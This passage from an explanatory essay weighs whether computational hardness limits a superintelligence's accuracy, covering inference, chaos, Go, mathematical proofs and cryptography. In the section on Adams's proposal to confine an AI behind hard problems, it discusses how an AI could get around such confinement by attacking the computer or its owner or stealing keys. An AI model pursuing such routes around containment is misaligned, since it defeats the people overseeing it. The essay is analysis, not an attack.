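| 1.307ⁿ | about 155 | about 258 | about 1,032 |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 213 | about 1,012 | about 1 million |
| n³ | 1 million | 10 billion | 10⁴⁰ |

These figures apply to particular running times. P ≠ NP alone only rules out methods whose running time stays polynomial as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that satisfiability is infeasible at n = 398 or any other given size. A method could in principle be fast on every formula that fits into the universe and slow only on larger ones.

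Handling forty extra variables can matter a great deal, even though it is a small increase in problem size. In the 600-disease network, a trillion times more computation would raise the number of positive findings that the best exact method can handle from about 20 to about 60. An agent that had failed on more than half of the clinical test cases would then compute nearly every posterior exactly.

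Small advantages in accuracy also add up over many decisions. An agent that is right about 55% of even-money bets has about a 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but together they had enormous consequences for the planet.

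A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post that dismisses complexity theory as a practical limit, objects that errors add up. If a plan depends on 20 independent predictions, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and an agent that is right 90% of the time will do so only 12% of the time. Long plans are unreliable for both agents, but the more accurate one is about three times as likely to succeed.

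The number of AIs also matters. A million copies of a program sharing one 2ⁿ search can handle only about 20 more variables than a single copy, but they can also work on a million different problems. Gwern argues that cheap copies of a human-level mind would transform society even if they were no better than people at any hard task.

### Ways around a hard problem

Gwern's main reply to the premise that most tasks are hard is that the proofs concern exact answers in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Specialized methods can also beat general ones. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them needs about 20 million comparisons. If the items are exam scores from 0 to 100, a program can instead count how often each score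 occurs, which takes about a million steps.

Two of Gwern's suggestions, giving up optimality and using randomness, work less well for Bayesian inference than these examples imply, because Dagum and Luby's theorem already covers approximations and randomized algorithms. The same objection applies to *10 quick takes about AGI*, which lists approximate and probabilistic solutions as ways around NP-hardness. Approximation works for tours on a map because a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. For arbitrary distances, finding a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest is NP-hard. Similarly, approximation makes inference tractable only if the networks or the evidence are also restricted in some way.

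Gwern's other suggestion, changing the problem, avoids this difficulty. A self-driving car may be worse than a human driver at judging distances from images, but a laser scanner can measure them directly. A warehouse robot doesn't have to infer its position from what it sees if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. In both cases the agent gets evidence that makes the inference easy. An agent can also act on the thing it wants to predict. A room's temperature is hard to forecast from the weather, but someone who installs a thermostat can predict it well. Gwern quotes a similar remark attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

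### Problems that stay out of reach

Critics of Gwern's essay reply that some important problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that an agent can't always avoid them. Predicting chaotic systems is one example. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the initial error is proportional to the spacing of the agent's simulation grid. A grid that is ten times finer takes about 10,000 times more computation, because it has ten times as many points in each of three dimensions and needs ten times as many time steps. With a trillion times more computation, the agent can make the grid 1,000 times finer, which halves the initial error about ten times and extends the forecast by about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, since errors at small scales grow faster.

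Much of this limit comes from the evidence. In weather forecasting, a finer grid helps little without finer measurements, and after enough weeks even an exact posterior would be spread over many kinds of weather. Control doesn't always help either. An agent that wants to predict how millions of people will react to a political move may be unable to influence most of them, and trying to would itself have effects that are hard to predict.

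In Go, by contrast, an agent has all the evidence. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are a perfect model of the game, so the exact answer to who would win a position with perfect play is certain. Any remaining uncertainty is entirely a computational gap. For a randomly chosen position on a full-size board, this gap may never close. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so an agent that had to examine each one would exceed Lloyd's limit by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. (No theorem rules out a shortcut for this board, because the hardness results for Go concern boards of every size.)

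A program doesn't need exact answers to beat people at Go, because people can't compute them either. Programs now judge positions far more accurately than the best players. Myhrvold argues that computational hardness protects human work, but in the same article he mentions Go as one of AI's most impressive successes. Gwern observes that this undermines the argument, since Go is hard in the sense Myhrvold relies on.

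Scheduling an airline's flights or finding every bug in a large program may be even harder to do perfectly than breaking a cipher. A cipher has to be easy to decrypt for anyone who holds the key, which restricts cryptographers to problems with a special structure, and the other two tasks have no such restriction. Critics therefore have a good answer when defenders of AI's potential say, as they sometimes do, that truly hard problems are rare outside cryptography, where people construct them on purpose. A superintelligence would probably have to accept imperfect schedules, as airlines do now, but its schedules could still be much better than theirs.

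### Evidence designed to be hard

Keith Adams, a software engineer, sees computational hardness as a source of safety. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Adams argues that people could confine an AI behind problems that no intelligence can solve, much as cryptographers protect messages. Even without such measures, Adams expects an AI to meet enough naturally occurring hard problems to confine it.

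Encryption can make a large computational gap unavoidable. Suppose an agent intercepts a message encrypted with a 256-bit key. The message is an order to either advance or wait, followed by a few hundred characters of ordinary English, and the agent considers both orders equally likely. Almost certainly only one key turns the message into readable English, so the exact posterior gives one of the orders a probability of nearly 1. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and a computer that had tried 10¹⁸ keys per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. If the cipher is secure, no feasible method does noticeably better than assigning each order a probability of 1/2. The expected squared penalty is then 0.25, compared with nearly zero for the exact posterior.

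If the sender instead uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, every message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well. The exact posterior therefore stays at 1/2, and unlimited computing power would not help.

With an ordinary cipher, the defender has the advantage as long as the best attack is to try every key. An attacker with a trillion times more computing power can try a trillion times more keys, but the defender can offset this by making the key 40 bits longer, which takes almost no extra computation. Trying every 400-bit key would take more operations than Lloyd's limit allows.

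The weak point is the assumption that exhaustive search is the best attack. Adams presents the security of ciphers as a consequence of complexity theory, but nobody has proved that the ciphers in use are secure, even assuming P ≠ NP. Anthropic reports that its Claude models first found errors in how programmers had implemented encryption and can now find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. A more intelligent attacker may therefore need far fewer steps than an exhaustive search would take.

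An attacker can also get the message without breaking the cipher. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including intercepting computers in the mail, tapping private cables and stealing keys. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence but doubts that this would stop it, since it could attack the computer or its owner instead. An agent that reads the order on the sender's screen forms an accurate belief without solving the hard problem, so the cipher limits only what the agent can infer from the intercepted text.

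Whether Adams's proposal would work therefore depends on both the mathematics and control of the other routes. People who communicate only through simple, isolated devices might keep their messages secret from a much more intelligent system, but this would not make them its equal in other respects.

Inputs designed to cause errors don't have to be hard in the cryptographic sense. The Go program KataGo lost to a program that amateurs could beat. A superintelligence might have similar weaknesses, and an opponent who found them could make it less accurate than people on particular inputs. But these weaknesses are specific to one system, and more training may remove them.

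### Mathematical proofs as a test

Theorem proving is one of the hard tasks on Gwern's list, so AI's results in mathematics can test whether a particular problem is unsolvable in practice because it belongs to a hard class. For a standard formal system, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete. If a proof has 1,000 symbols and each could be any of ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far more than anyone could check within Lloyd's limit. Someone who knew only this might have expected machines to remain unable to solve famous open problems.

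OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI said the effort began on September 1, a week before the announcement, though there was a dispute about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes problem was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

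The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is an even stronger example. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described it as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try, and its first 650 ideas all failed. On a second attempt, the model coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new partial result, but not a proof. A proof found with AI followed in November.

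These results show that an agent can solve particular instances of a hard problem without anything like an exhaustive search, including some that experts had failed to solve for decades. They don't contradict any hardness theorem, since a program that quickly found every short proof would still imply P = NP.

Some of the difficulty of Erdős's conjecture may have had little to do with computation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that progress was slow because people believed the conjecture was true. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in the same article that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that a reputation for being hard can discourage people from working on a problem, and he expects language models to find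 more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If so, the failure of many experts to solve a problem like planted clique is weaker evidence that it is hard than it seems.

The evidence from mathematics is selective, because successes attract more attention than failures, which were the large majority in OpenAI's October release. Mathematics also favors AI because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can try many ideas, discard the ones that fail and train on the ones that work. A computer cannot check a posterior probability of 0.37 this way, because checking it generally means solving the same counting problem. A system can compare its forecasts with outcomes, but that takes many forecasts and measures their average accuracy, not whether a particular probability was right.

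### How close people are to the ceiling

A superintelligence could be much more accurate than people only where people fall well short of the best feasible accuracy. Someone who assigns probability 1/2 to heads on every toss of a fair coin already does as well as possible without detailed measurements of each toss, and many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A superintelligence would have little or no advantage in these cases because the evidence is poor or the problem is easy, not because of computational hardness.

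On hard problems, the theorems still allow one agent to be far more accurate than another. Suppose a doctor's estimates typically differ from the correct posterior probability by 0.3, and a machine's by 0.05. The doctor's squared error is then 0.09, which is 36 times the machine's 0.0025. Both could still be off by more than 0.49 on some inputs, as Dagum and Luby's theorem requires of any fast method.

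The size of the difference in a given field is an empirical question. Gwern argues that to establish a limit on what an AI can do, someone would have to work out how much more data and computation improve its performance on specific tasks, and what that improvement is worth. The history of Go suggests that people are poor judges of how close they are to the best possible performance. They had studied the game for more than two thousand years before programs showed that the best players were still making many mistakes.
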